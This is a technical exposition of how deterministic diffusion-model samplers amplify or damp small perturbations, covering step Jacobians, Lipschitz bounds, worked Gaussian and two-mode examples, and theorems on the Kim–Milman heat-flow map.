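# How diffusion samplers amplify or damp small perturbations: Lipschitz bounds and contraction of the deterministic sampling map

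## The sampling map and the ways to measure its sensitivity

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that generates images, sound or other data by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. To train one, developers add noise of a known strength to real examples and fit a neural network to estimate the originals. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025), a monograph on the field, treats sampling (the generation of a new example) as numerically solving a differential equation whose solutions run from noise to data.

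Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, so one starting point can lead to many images. Deterministic samplers add none, so they turn the same starting noise into the same output every time if the network, prompt and sequence of steps are fixed. Such a sampler is a function, and its sensitivity is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. Small changes come from rounding, image edits, the network's own errors and attackers. Whether the sampler damps or amplifies them affects how reproducible its images are and whether a diffusion model can help protect other systems from manipulated images.

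### From noise to output

Noising mixes a clean example x_0 with Gaussian noise:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

Here ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for each pixel value, and t labels the noise level. The noise schedule consists of α_t, which sets how much signal remains, and σ_t, which sets how much noise there is. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (Ranganath and Singhal, 2026) uses this general form to cover the two dominant conventions, which were named in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020). Variance-exploding noising leaves the signal unchanged (α_t = 1) and lets σ_t grow very large. Variance-preserving noising shrinks the signal as the noise grows, so that α_t² + σ_t² = 1.

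At each noise level the noisy data have a probability density. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of that density, a vector pointing from x_t towards places where noisy data are more common. The denoiser, D_t(x_t), is the average of all the clean examples that could have produced x_t, weighted by how probable each one is. A network trained to minimise squared error in recovering clean data approximates this average. Score and denoiser carry the same information:

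D_t(x_t) = (x_t + σ_t² · score) / α_t

*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) gives the relation between the score and the denoiser for α_t = 1, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) treats general schedules. The score Jacobian and the denoiser Jacobian are the matrices of derivatives of these two functions with respect to the noisy input. They describe how each function's output changes when the noisy image changes, and most of the later evidence concerns them.

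Noising is a random process, but Song and colleagues showed that it has a deterministic counterpart, the probability flow ODE (ordinary differential equation), whose solutions have the same distribution at every noise level. In the variance-exploding convention, with σ itself as the clock, Karras and colleagues write it in a form that amounts to

dx/dσ = (x − D(x; σ)) / σ

Sampling runs this equation from large σ down to zero, and at each moment the state moves towards the denoiser's current estimate. The equation matches the random process only in its distribution at each noise level. As Ranganath and Singhal stress, individual paths differ, so a finding about the stability of a random sampler does not automatically carry over to the deterministic one.

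A computer has to take finite steps. The standard first-order scheme is DDIM, which Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced. To go from level t to a lower level r, the sampler asks the denoiser for the clean image, works out which noise would account for the rest of x_t, and mixes the two again in the proportions that belong to level r. Collecting terms gives

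x_r = (σ_r/σ_t) x_t + (α_r − α_t σ_r/σ_t) D_t(x_t)

The two factors in front of x_t and D_t(x_t) are the step coefficients. With α = 1 and a step from σ = 2 to σ = 1, both equal one half, and the new state lies midway between the old state and the denoiser's estimate. In the last step σ_r is zero and the output is simply the denoiser's estimate. (Readers who consult the DDIM paper should know that its α_t is the square of the one used here, and that its σ_t stands for the freshly added noise, which DDIM sets to zero.)

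Each step maps one vector to another, so N steps compose into a single function, the sampling map F = F_N ∘ … ∘ F_1, which takes the starting noise to the finished output. The map depends on the network, prompt, schedule and solver. Going from 50 steps to 100, or replacing DDIM with Heun's method, gives a different function with its own sensitivity. Heun's method is the second-order scheme that Karras and colleagues prefer, and it evaluates the network twice in nearly every step. Theorists mostly study an idealised version with the exact score and infinitely small steps, which can be called the exact sampling map. Running the equation in the other direction, from an image to the noise that should generate it, is called inversion.

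### Jacobian, singular values and Lipschitz constants

Let F be the sampling map, z the starting noise, and δ a change to z. The gain is the length of the output change divided by the length of the input change, |F(z + δ) − F(z)| / |δ|, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The map contracts the change if the gain is below 1 and expands it if the gain is above 1.

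For small δ, the output changes by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the sampling map at z. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so J has about 9.4 million entries. The singular value decomposition makes a matrix this large easier to interpret by finding 3,072 mutually perpendicular input directions that J sends to mutually perpendicular output directions. Each input direction has a singular value s_i, which is the gain for a small push in that direction. The map can therefore contract along some directions and expand along others at the same point. Much of the literature calls directions on-manifold if the data vary much along them and off-manifold if the data hardly vary along them.

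By the chain rule, J is the product of the Jacobians of the individual steps. The score Jacobian and the step coefficients determine each of these factors. The largest singular value of the product is at most the product of the factors' largest singular values, and may be far smaller. Suppose one step doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next step does the reverse. Each step has a largest gain of 2, so the bound is 4, but the two steps together leave every change as it was. Such bounds are valid but often very loose, and the looseness can compound over dozens of steps.

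The local Lipschitz constant at z is the largest singular value of J there. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest gain over all pairs of inputs, and for a smooth map it equals the supremum of the local constants. The two can differ greatly. The function tanh(10z), which sends most of the line close to either −1 or +1, has slope 10 at z = 0 and a slope below one millionth at z = 1. Its global constant is therefore 10, even though it maps nearby inputs around z = 1 to almost the same output. A generator that maps inputs to distinct kinds of image may well have this shape somewhere, and its global constant would then describe only the boundary between those kinds.

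For differential equations there is another kind of bound. Write the sampling equation as dx/dτ = v(x, τ), with τ increasing as the noise falls. If

⟨v(x, τ) − v(y, τ), x − y⟩ ≤ m(τ) |x − y|²

for all x and y, then m is a one-sided Lipschitz bound, and the distance between two solutions grows by at most the factor exp(∫ m dτ). Negative m means that solutions approach each other. The more familiar route bounds the size of v's Jacobian by a number L ≥ 0 and gets the factor exp(∫ L dτ). Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models*, use that route to study how errors grow when a few learned maps replace a long sampling run.

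The factor exp(∫ L dτ) is never below 1, because L is nonnegative even when the equation shrinks distances. For v(x) = −3x run for one unit of time, L = 3 and m = −3, so exp(∫ L dτ) is about 20, while exp(∫ m dτ) is about 0.05, which is also the true gain. The L-based bound can therefore be large even when the map contracts strongly. The one-sided bound, however, holds for only one direction of time. When the same equation runs backwards, every distance grows by a factor of about 20, which matters for inversion.

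### Worst-case and typical gain

An attacker who can choose δ freely will look for the direction with the largest singular value. Rounding noise has no such preference. Its effect depends on all the singular values together, and for a random Gaussian perturbation in d dimensions the natural summary is their root mean square:

typical gain = √((s_1² + … + s_d²) / d)

In high dimensions, a map's worst-case gain can be well above 1 while its typical gain is well below 1, so whether the map counts as contracting depends on which measure is used. Suppose that in 3,072 dimensions one singular value is 20 and the other 3,071 are 0.1. The worst-case gain is 20. The squared singular values add up to about 430.7, and dividing by 3,072 and taking the square root gives a typical gain of about 0.37. A random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.018 along any given direction, so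 most random perturbations have only a small component along the direction that the map amplifies.

Even the root mean square needs careful interpretation, because in this example the single large direction supplies 93% of the average squared output change, which makes the gain vary a good deal between random perturbations. Half of all random perturbations have a gain below about 0.26, and roughly six in a thousand have a gain above 1. An experimenter who tries a hundred random perturbations could easily see only contraction. That result would be correct for random noise but would not show how the map responds to perturbations chosen by an attacker.

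The product of the singular values is the factor by which the map scales small volumes. Song and colleagues used the probability flow ODE to compute the likelihood a model assigns to an image, and that calculation tracks how the flow expands or contracts small volumes. A map can shrink volumes and still increase some distances. In the example, the volume factor is 20 × 0.1^3071, which is effectively zero, but one direction still expands twentyfold.

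### What gets perturbed

Later evidence concerns five sorts of perturbation, and a gain for one of them is not a gain for another.

- The starting noise. The change passes through every step, and the Jacobian of the whole sampling map governs it.
- An intermediate state. Only the remaining steps act on the change. Gao and colleagues write Φ_{s←t} for the flow from level t to a lower level s, and each such segment has its own Jacobian and its own Lipschitz constant. A sampler can be sensitive late and insensitive early, or the reverse.
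- An image that someone noises and then denoises. This is the situation in purification, where a defender adds noise to a possibly attacked image and denoises it before a classifier sees it. If the attacker has added δ to the image, the noisy state changes by α_t δ, and the remaining steps act on that.
- The prompt, or any other conditioning input. It enters the network afresh at every step, so changing it alters the function itself. Ranganath and Singhal describe conditioning as a perturbation of the learned field along the path. The gain then compares a change in pixels with a change in the numbers that encode the text, and the threshold of 1 loses its meaning.
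- Errors of the network or the solver. A new one arises at each step and passes through the steps that follow. To first order, the total output error is the sum of these errors, each multiplied by the Jacobian of the steps still to come.

Unlike the others, purification involves random noise, so two runs on the same image give different outputs. Comparing a clean image with an attacked one across separate runs therefore mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of the noise draw. Researchers can remove the effect of the draw with fixed randomness, which means using the same random numbers for both images. The procedure then becomes a deterministic function with an ordinary gain. With deterministic denoising, that gain is α_t times the gain of the remaining steps in the direction of the attack. It measures how far two outputs drift apart under shared noise, but not how much the output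 varies when the noise is fresh.

Solver errors depend on the scheme as well as on the map. Karras and colleagues note that the error of a single Euler step, the kind DDIM takes, scales as h², where h is the step size, and the error of a Heun step scales as h³. Smaller steps therefore reduce each error in the sum, but they have little effect on how much later steps amplify it. That amplification approaches that of the underlying differential equation as the steps get finer.

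### The same generator in different units

Gain is a ratio of two lengths, so its value depends on the units of both. This matters for diffusion models because the two noising conventions start from noise of very different sizes. A variance-preserving sampler starts from noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the table by Karras and colleagues, their own design starts from a standard deviation of 80 and the earlier variance-exploding design from 100.

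The conventions differ only by a rescaling of the state at each noise level, so the same trained network can produce the same images in both, but the Jacobian of the sampling map changes. If a change of length 1 in the unit-variance noise changes the image by 2, the equivalent change in noise of standard deviation 80 has length 80 and still changes the image by 2. The gain is 2 in the first convention and 0.025 in the second, so one paper could report expansion and another contraction for the same generator. The gain also depends, to a lesser extent, on the output scale, and doubles if pixels are stored from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.

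Multiplying the state by a factor c(t) at each noise level also multiplies the gain of a single step from t to r by c(r)/c(t). The factor that turns variance-exploding states into variance-preserving ones is 1/√(1 + σ²), so for a step from σ = 2 to σ = 1 the ratio is about 1.58. A step with gain 0.8 in the variance-exploding description therefore has gain 1.26 in the variance-preserving one. Over a whole run the intermediate factors cancel, and only the factors at the two ends affect the total gain. In continuous time the same rescaling adds the growth rate of c to the one-sided Lipschitz bound, which can turn a negative bound positive.

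Changing units by uniformly rescaling the input and output does not affect the ratio of one singular value to another, or the ratio of worst-case to typical gain, which is about 53 in the example above. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of the quantity that changes also removes the dependence on units, because the gain then compares a relative change in the image with a relative change in the noise. If a source uses neither approach, its constant is hard to interpret without knowing how large its starting noise was.

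## How the score Jacobian and the step coefficients stretch or shrink a perturbation

The gain of the sampling map depends on the gains of its steps, and the Jacobian of a DDIM step is easy to derive. For two simple kinds of data, the full sequence of steps can be solved exactly. These two cases include strong contraction, strong expansion and the errors that coarse steps introduce.

### The Jacobian of one step

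A DDIM step from level t to a lower level r adds a multiple of the current state to a multiple of the denoiser's estimate. Differentiating with respect to x_t gives the step Jacobian

M = (σ_r/σ_t) I + (α_r − α_t σ_r/σ_t) ∇D_t

where I is the identity matrix and ∇D_t is the denoiser Jacobian at x_t. The first term shrinks every change by the same factor, σ_r/σ_t. The second adds back whatever part of the change passes through the denoiser, and its coefficient is positive because a denoising step always raises the ratio of signal to noise. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026), which concerns models that generate actions instead of images, derives step Jacobians of this kind both for DDIM and for DDPM, the standard sampler that adds fresh noise.

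Since the denoiser is a rescaled form of the score, its Jacobian is a rescaled form of the score Jacobian H_t:

∇D_t = (I + σ_t² H_t) / α_t

A second identity explains why the denoiser is sensitive in some directions and not in others. In the denoiser's average, the weight of a clean example x_0 is its probability multiplied by exp(−|x_t − α_t x_0|² / 2σ_t²). Moving x_t slightly in some direction increases the weight of the examples that lie further along that direction and reduces the weight of the others. The average therefore moves in proportion to how widely the candidates are spread. Carrying out the differentiation gives

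∇D_t = (α_t/σ_t²) C_t

where C_t is the posterior covariance, the covariance of the candidate clean examples under those weights. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, prove the identity for α = 1. A proof in *Faster Diffusion Models via Higher-Order Approximation* (2025) uses the same relation for variance-preserving noising, written for the score Jacobian.

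A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the same is true of the exact denoiser's Jacobian and of M. If λ is an eigenvalue of ∇D_t, a small change along its eigenvector has gain

σ_r/σ_t + (α_r − α_t σ_r/σ_t) λ

This factor is never less than σ_r/σ_t. It is close to that minimum in directions where the noisy image nearly determines the clean image, because the candidate clean images differ little there and λ is near zero. Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe the eigenvalues as shrinkage factors, because the denoiser keeps the components of the noisy image with λ near 1 and removes those with λ near 0. They add that the Jacobians of trained networks are only approximately symmetric and nonnegative, so this analysis is approximate for real models.

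### When a step expands

Setting the gain equal to 1 and solving for λ gives the eigenvalue above which a step expands:

λ > (σ_t − σ_r) / (σ_t α_r − σ_r α_t)

Li and Zeng (2026), in *Mitigating the Contractivity Trap in Diffusion ODEs via Stein Stabilization*, derive this threshold and note that it equals 1 whenever α = 1. When α = 1, λ is the posterior variance of the clean image divided by the noise variance σ_t², so a step expands perturbations in exactly the directions where the posterior variance is larger than the noise variance. Equivalently, the score Jacobian has a positive eigenvalue in those directions, which means that the log-density of the noisy data curves upwards, as it does in a valley between two peaks.

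In the variance-preserving convention, the threshold depends on the step. It is close to α_t for very small steps and equals 1 for the last step, which removes all the remaining noise. Some steps therefore expand perturbations in one convention and contract them in the other, as in the earlier example where a gain of 0.8 became 1.26. *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that dividing the state by α_t reduces the equation for every schedule to the same one, with σ_t/α_t in place of σ. In those units the threshold is always 1.

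With α = 1, Kadkhodaie and colleagues show that the exact denoiser's expected squared error equals σ² times the expected sum of the eigenvalues of its Jacobian. If an image has 3,072 values and the denoiser's remaining error is 1% of the noise variance, the eigenvalues average 0.01 and sum to about 31. On average, fewer than 31 directions can then have an eigenvalue above 1. An accurate denoiser must therefore contract perturbations in most directions, though it may expand them in a few.

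Li and Zeng use the threshold to certify that a step contracts. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the denoiser, the triangle inequality bounds the Lipschitz constant of the step by σ_r/σ_t + (α_r − α_t σ_r/σ_t) L, and the step is guaranteed to contract if this bound is below 1. They call the loss of this guarantee the "contractivity trap", because larger steps and more expressive denoisers both make the condition harder to satisfy. In their appendix, they make the stronger claim that a step does not contract if L is at or above the threshold. This is true for the exact denoiser, because its Jacobian has no negative eigenvalues, so the two terms never cancel and the bound is attained. The Jacobian of a trained network may have negative or complex eigenvalues, and the step can then contract even if L is at or above the threshold.

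The noise schedule alone cannot guarantee contraction. *On the Asymptotic Mean Square Error Optimality of Diffusion Models* (Fesl, Böck and colleagues, 2025) studies DDPM with its fresh noise switched off and states a Lipschitz constant below 1 for every step except the last, computed only from the schedule. Each step adds a multiple of the state to a multiple of the denoiser's estimate, and the stated constant is just the coefficient of the state. The proof assigns the previous state an uncertainty that is the same in all directions and for all inputs, which leaves out the uncertainty about the clean image. When the posterior covariance is included, the constant is the smallest gain the step can have, not the largest. For Gaussian data with variance 4, a step from α² = 0.81 to α² = 0.9 has a constant of about 0.50 by the paper's formula but an actual gain of 1.02.

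### Multiplying the steps

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the sampling map is the product M_N ⋯ M_1, with each factor evaluated at the state that the trajectory has reached. In the limit of infinitely small steps the product becomes a differential equation. For α = 1 it is

dJ/dσ = −σ H J

where J now denotes the Jacobian of the flow from the starting noise down to level σ. *Higher-order Diffusion Sampling via Chebyshev Interpolation and Gauss--Seidel Iterations* (2026) gives the equivalent integral equation for the state divided by α. If the eigenvectors of H stay the same along the whole trajectory, the logarithms of the gains simply add up. Usually the eigenvectors turn, and the eigenvalues depend on where the trajectory is.

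The product of the steps' largest gains can far exceed the true gain, as the earlier example of two steps that undo each other showed. It can also be too large because each step's global constant is the gain at the most sensitive point for that noise level, and there may be no trajectory that passes through all of those points. If an early branching multiplies small differences by 30 and a later one in a different part of the space does the same, the product of the global constants is 900, even if every trajectory passes through only one of the two branchings.

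The bound can also lose a minus sign. Many networks predict the noise, from which the sampler computes the clean image by subtraction. Li and Zeng give a second bound for this case, in terms of the Lipschitz constant L_ε of the noise prediction:

σ_r/σ_t + (1 + σ_t L_ε)(α_r/α_t − σ_r/σ_t)

This expression is never below α_r/α_t, which is at least 1, so it can never show that a step contracts. The step contracts because it subtracts a term, but the bound adds the size of that term. For Gaussian data with variance 0.01 in every direction, α = 1, and seven steps that each halve the noise, from σ = 80 to σ = 0.625, the true gain over all seven steps is about 0.0079, but the product of the bounds is about 17. A large product of step bounds is therefore weak evidence that a sampler amplifies perturbations.

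### Gaussian data

For Gaussian data every gain has a closed form. Suppose the data have mean zero and variance c in some direction, independent of the other directions. At level t the noisy data have variance α_t² c + σ_t² in that direction. The exact flow is linear here, and it has to turn the noisy distribution at one level into the noisy distribution at the next, so its gain from t to r must be the ratio of the two standard deviations:

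√((α_r² c + σ_r²) / (α_t² c + σ_t²))

From unit noise (α = 0, σ = 1) to clean data (α = 1, σ = 0), the gain along a direction with data variance c is √c. A direction with variance 4 has gain 2, and a direction with variance 0.01 has gain 0.1. The same trained generator can expand changes along the data manifold and contract changes that point off it.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained convolutional and transformer networks on two separate sets of 30,000 small face images and started all of them from the same noise. The networks produced similar faces, and the Gaussian formula, which uses only the mean and covariance of the training images, produced faces that resembled them. This supports the formula as a first approximation of the image a given starting noise produces. It is weaker evidence for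 the formula's gains, because two functions can have similar values but quite different slopes. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) provides some direct support for one qualitative prediction. It found that random changes to the starting noise left the image almost the same, while changes along the leading singular directions altered it visibly.

Generating an image is only one of the operations in which these gains matter. In purification with fixed randomness, the noising multiplies a change in the image by α, and the exact flow back to clean data multiplies it by √(c / (α² c + σ²)). The combined gain is

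√(α² c / (α² c + σ²))

which is below 1 for every c and every positive amount of noise. In a direction with variance 4, noised to α² = σ² = 0.5, the flow alone expands a change by about 1.26, but the noising has already shrunk it by about 0.71, and together they contract it to 0.89. In a direction with variance 0.01 the combined gain is 0.10. Unlike the gain from noise to image, this one compares an image with an image, so the choice between variance-preserving and variance-exploding noising does not affect it.

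If inversion and regeneration are both run exactly, regeneration undoes inversion, so together they have a gain of 1 in every direction for any data distribution. A change to the image therefore survives unaltered, even if an attacker made it. Inversion alone multiplies a change by 1/√c, which is 0.5 for a variance c of 4 and 10 for a variance of 0.01, and regeneration alone multiplies it by √c. An error that enters the noise vector between the two passes only through regeneration, so it is multiplied by √c.

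| Operation on Gaussian data | Gain | c = 4 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate from unit noise, exact flow | √c | 2 | 0.1 |
| Noise to α² = σ² = 0.5, then denoise by the exact flow, with fixed randomness | √(c/(c+1)) | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Invert exactly, then regenerate exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generate from unit noise in two DDIM steps through α² = σ² = 0.5 | c/(c+1) | 0.80 | 0.0099 |

The last row shows how much the solver matters. The exact denoiser returns the mean of the data when its input is pure noise, so its Jacobian is zero and the first step has gain σ_r, about 0.71. The second step returns the denoiser's estimate, whose gain is √2 · c/(c+1), so the two steps together have gain c/(c+1). In a direction with c = 4, the exact map doubles a perturbation, but these two steps shrink it to 0.8 of its size. The generated data therefore have variance 0.64 in that direction instead of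 the correct 4.

This error always has the same sign for Gaussian data. Substituting the Gaussian denoiser into the step Jacobian and simplifying gives a gain of

(c α_t α_r + σ_t σ_r) / (c α_t² + σ_t²)

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is never larger than the exact gain between the same two levels. Every DDIM step contracts at least as much as the flow it approximates. With steps equally spaced in the angle whose cosine is α and whose sine is σ, four steps give gains of 1.33 and 0.023 for the two directions, and fifty give 1.94 and 0.088. The off-manifold direction converges more slowly, because its variance is small and most of the change in its gain happens in the last few steps. A gain measured with a few-step sampler may therefore say more about the solver than about the underlying map.

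### Two modes

The largest gains occur at boundaries between kinds of image, which Gaussian data do not have. The simplest data set with such a boundary is an equal mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians centred at +1 and −1, each with standard deviation 0.25.

In one dimension, the exact sampling map sends each percentile of the noise to the same percentile of the data. Solutions of the differential equation cannot cross, so the map keeps starting values in order, and this is the only order-preserving map that turns the noise distribution into the data distribution. It is called the monotone rearrangement, and its slope at z is the noise density at z divided by the data density at the output.

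The point z = 0 maps to 0, the boundary between the modes. The noise density there is about 0.40 and the data density is about 0.00054, so the slope is about 745 and the map amplifies a small perturbation by that factor. The centre of the right-hand mode is the 75th percentile of the data, so it comes from z ≈ 0.67. The noise density at that z is about 0.32 and the data density at the centre is about 0.80, so the slope is about 0.40 and the map shrinks a small perturbation to about 40% of its size.

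Such extreme gains are rare. About 88% of starting values have a slope below 1, and only about 6 in 10,000 have a slope above 100. The gain of 745 also applies only to tiny changes. Moving the starting value from −0.05 to +0.05 moves the output from −0.56 to +0.56, a gain of about 11, because the output cannot move much further than the distance between the modes. The global Lipschitz constant describes the map only at the boundary, as it does for tanh(10z).

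The score Jacobian shows when the expansion happens. For α = 1, its value on the trajectory that stays at zero is (1 − S)/S², where S = 0.0625 + σ² is the variance of each noised mode. This is negative as long as σ is above about 0.97. Until then the two modes blur into one peak and nearby solutions approach each other. Below 0.97 a valley opens between the peaks, the sign changes, and the rest of the flow multiplies a small difference by about 452. (The remaining factor of 1.65 comes from the earlier part of the run, expressed relative to unit noise.)

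Stančević and Ambrogioni (2025), in *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion*, describe this as the general way a diffusion model settles on one outcome. Near a branching point, the score becomes weak in some direction, the score Jacobian gains an expanding direction, and small differences between neighbouring trajectories grow exponentially for a while. Their analysis assumes the exact score, and they caution that a learned field need not be the gradient of any log-density. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) finds the same pattern in a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where a small central region of the noise maps to a much larger region of the output.

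Wan and colleagues prove that trajectories first move towards the mean of the data and later towards local clusters. Attraction to a cluster does not imply contraction, because it concerns only the distance from a single trajectory to a set. Two trajectories on opposite sides of a boundary between clusters can both approach clusters while moving away from each other.

The two-mode case also shows that the gain of noising and then denoising is not always below 1, as it was for a Gaussian of any variance. If the noisy state at α² = σ² = 0.5 lands on the boundary, the gain is about 452 when denoising follows the exact flow and the randomness is fixed. Most noise draws do not land there, but for those that land close to it, a small change in the original image can decide which mode the denoised image belongs to.

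This steepness does not appear when the steps are coarse. Two DDIM steps through the same midpoint give a slope of about 0.94 at the boundary and smaller slopes everywhere else, so the two-step sampler is a contraction, even though the exact map for the same data has a slope of 745. But a sampler must be steep somewhere to produce two well-separated modes from a single Gaussian, so the two-step sampler generates the wrong distribution. The exact map sends a starting value of 0.5 to about 0.93, inside the right-hand mode, whereas the two-step sampler sends it to about 0.44, in the gap between the modes.

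### Volume and entropy

The slope formula for one dimension has a counterpart in n dimensions, though it fixes only the product of the singular values. A small region of noise around z and its image around F(z) contain the same probability. If the region's volume grows, its density must fall in proportion, so

s_1 · s_2 ⋯ s_n = p_noise(z) / p_data(F(z))

Taking the n-th root gives the geometric mean of the singular values:

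geometric mean = (p_noise(z) / p_data(F(z)))^(1/n)

*Instability in Diffusion ODEs* uses this quantity as its indicator of instability. If the geometric mean is above 1, at least one singular value must be above 1. The map therefore expands in some direction wherever the model's density at an output is lower than the noise density at its starting point. The converse fails, because a map that shrinks volumes can still expand in one direction.

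Averaging the logarithm over generated samples turns the densities into entropies:

average of log(geometric mean) = (entropy of the data − entropy of the noise) / n

where entropy is the average of −log density. For two well-separated modes the right-hand side has a simple value. Shrinking the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25 subtracts log 4 from the entropy, and having two modes to choose from adds log 2. The average log slope is therefore almost exactly log 0.5. A map whose largest slope is 745 contracts by half on the logarithmic average. A Gaussian with the same variance as this mixture, 1.0625, would have a slope of 1.03 everywhere. Among all distributions with a given covariance the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so the Gaussian formula can only overestimate the average log gain, however badly it underestimates the extremes.

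The average is over images that the model generates, which seldom come from its low-density regions. A real, edited or attacked photograph may not be typical of the model, so its density ratio can be far from the average. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* relies on this difference, because its argument concerns real images in regions where the model assigns little probability.

The entropy identity also holds at each noise level. For α = 1, the logarithm of volume changes at a rate set by the sum of the eigenvalues of the score Jacobian. That sum averages to minus the mean squared length of the score, so the flow contracts volume on average at every noise level. Stančević and Ambrogioni connect the same sum to the uncertainty about which clean image will emerge. When σ falls by a small fraction ε, this uncertainty falls by εΣλ, where Σλ is the average sum of the eigenvalues of the denoiser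 Jacobian, and the log-volume changes on average by ε(Σλ − n). The flow therefore contracts volume least at the noise levels where this uncertainty falls most.

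## What theorems guarantee for the exact sampling map

Solving the exact flow gave a largest gain of 2 for Gaussian data with variance 4 and 745 for the two-mode mixture. Most data distributions don't allow such a calculation, so mathematicians assume something about the shape of the data density and prove an upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant L of the sampling map. All the bounds below are for starting noise with unit variance.

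### The Kim–Milman map

The main results come from pure mathematics. In 2012 Young-Heon Kim and Emanuel Milman constructed a function that turns a standard Gaussian into another distribution. If such a function has a finite Lipschitz constant, many inequalities about Gaussian quantities carry over to the other distribution. Kim and Milman let the distribution relax to a Gaussian under the same noising that variance-preserving diffusion models use, found the deterministic flow that passes through the same distributions, and ran it backwards. Mikulincer and Shenfeld (2022), in *On the Lipschitz properties of transportation along heat flows*, write out this flow. With α = e^(−t) and σ² = 1 − e^(−2t), it amounts to

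dx/dt = −(x + score)

This is the variance-preserving probability flow ODE, so the Kim–Milman map, also known as the heat-flow map, is the exact sampling map.

Let θ(t) be an upper bound on the eigenvalues of I + H_t at all points x, where H_t is the score Jacobian. Mikulincer and Shenfeld prove that

L ≤ exp(∫ θ(t) dt)

with the integral running from t = 0 (data) to infinity (pure noise). Neeman (2022), in *Lipschitz changes of variables via heat flow*, gives a short proof. Take two solutions that run from data to noise. The logarithm of the distance between them never falls faster than at the rate θ(t), so noising can shrink the distance by at most the factor exp(−∫ θ dt). Sampling retraces the same paths, so it can enlarge the distance by at most exp(∫ θ dt). This is a one-sided Lipschitz bound for the sampling equation, and noise levels at which θ is negative reduce it.

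The identities for the score Jacobian turn the matrix into a statement about the posterior covariance C_t:

I + H_t = (α²/σ²)(C_t/σ² − I)

To bound L, it is therefore enough to bound how much uncertainty about the clean image a noisy image can leave.

### Strongly log-concave data

A density p is strongly log-concave with constant a > 0 if every eigenvalue of −∇² log p is at least a everywhere. Its logarithm then curves downwards at least as sharply as that of a Gaussian with variance 1/a, so the density has a single peak. Luis Caffarelli proved in 2000 that the optimal transport map from a standard Gaussian to such a density has L ≤ 1/√a. This is the map that moves probability with the smallest mean squared displacement. Fathi, Mikulincer and Shenfeld (2023) point out in *Transportation onto log-Lipschitz perturbations* that it coincides with the Kim–Milman map in one dimension but differs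 from it in general. Caffarelli's theorem therefore does not automatically cover diffusion sampling, but Kim and Milman proved the same bound for their map.

The proof for the heat-flow map starts from the posterior density, which is the data density multiplied by a Gaussian factor. This factor raises the strong log-concavity constant from a to a + α²/σ². By the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, the posterior variance in any direction is then at most 1/(a + α²/σ²). Substituting this into the formula for I + H_t and integrating gives log L ≤ −½ log a, or L ≤ 1/√a. For Gaussian data with variance 1/a in every direction, each step is an equality, so the bound cannot be improved. It does not depend on the dimension. If a is at least 1, the exact map never increases a distance.

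Mikulincer and Shenfeld also prove a bound for the reverse direction. If no eigenvalue of −∇² log p exceeds B, the inverse map, from data to noise, has a Lipschitz constant of at most √B. Sampling therefore leaves any small change with at least 1/√B of its original size. In the two-mode example, B is 16, so the gain is at least 0.25 everywhere. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, no finite B exists, and the theorem does not limit how strongly sampling contracts or inversion expands.

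### Bounded data and Gaussian mixtures

The assumption of a single peak rules out most interesting data. Mikulincer and Shenfeld relax it by allowing the constant, now called κ, to be zero or negative, provided that the data fill a convex region of finite diameter D. If κD² < 4, then

L ≤ (D/2) exp((1 − κD²/4)/2)

At high noise, the proof uses Popoviciu's inequality, by which a quantity confined to an interval of length D has variance at most D²/4. The integral of this estimate diverges at low noise, so there the proof relies on κ. Bounded support alone could not be enough, because no continuous function turns a Gaussian into a distribution split between two isolated points. For κ = 0, the Lipschitz bound is about 0.82D. The best earlier estimate, for the optimal transport map, was larger by a factor of order √n in n dimensions.

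Their theorem on Gaussian mixtures allows several peaks. Suppose each example is a component mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every direction, and no two means lie further apart than R. Rescaling their result for s = 1 gives

L ≤ s · exp(R²/(8s²))

The bound does not depend on the number of components, their weights or the dimension. For s = 1, the uncertainty within a component cancels the −I in the formula above, leaving only the uncertainty about which component the image came from. After scaling to the noisy image, this remaining uncertainty has variance at most α²R²/4, and integrating over t gives the exponent R²/8.

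Two equally likely components attain this bound. With R = 2 and s = 0.25, the bound equals 745, the gain at the boundary in the two-mode example. Halving the width of the modes at the same separation raises the bound to about ten trillion. These constants come from a revised version of the paper, whose acknowledgements credit ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with improving the key estimates and showing that the mixture bound is optimal.

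Gao and colleagues derive a bound for the same kind of mixture that shows when in the run the sensitivity can arise. With S = α²s² + σ², the variance of each noised component, and time measured as above, they bound the size of the velocity's Jacobian by

|1 − 1/S| + α²R²/(4S²)

The first term is present even for a single Gaussian. The second comes from the separation of the means and becomes large late in sampling, when the components are narrow compared with the distances between them. Over an infinitely long run with s < 1, the factor is (1/s) exp(R²/(8s²)), or about 11,900 for the two-mode data, which is 16 times the true maximum. The excess arises because each component's narrowing contracts distances, but the absolute value in the first term turns this contraction into expansion in the bound. Gao and colleagues emphasise that their factor is an upper limit and not the actual amplification.

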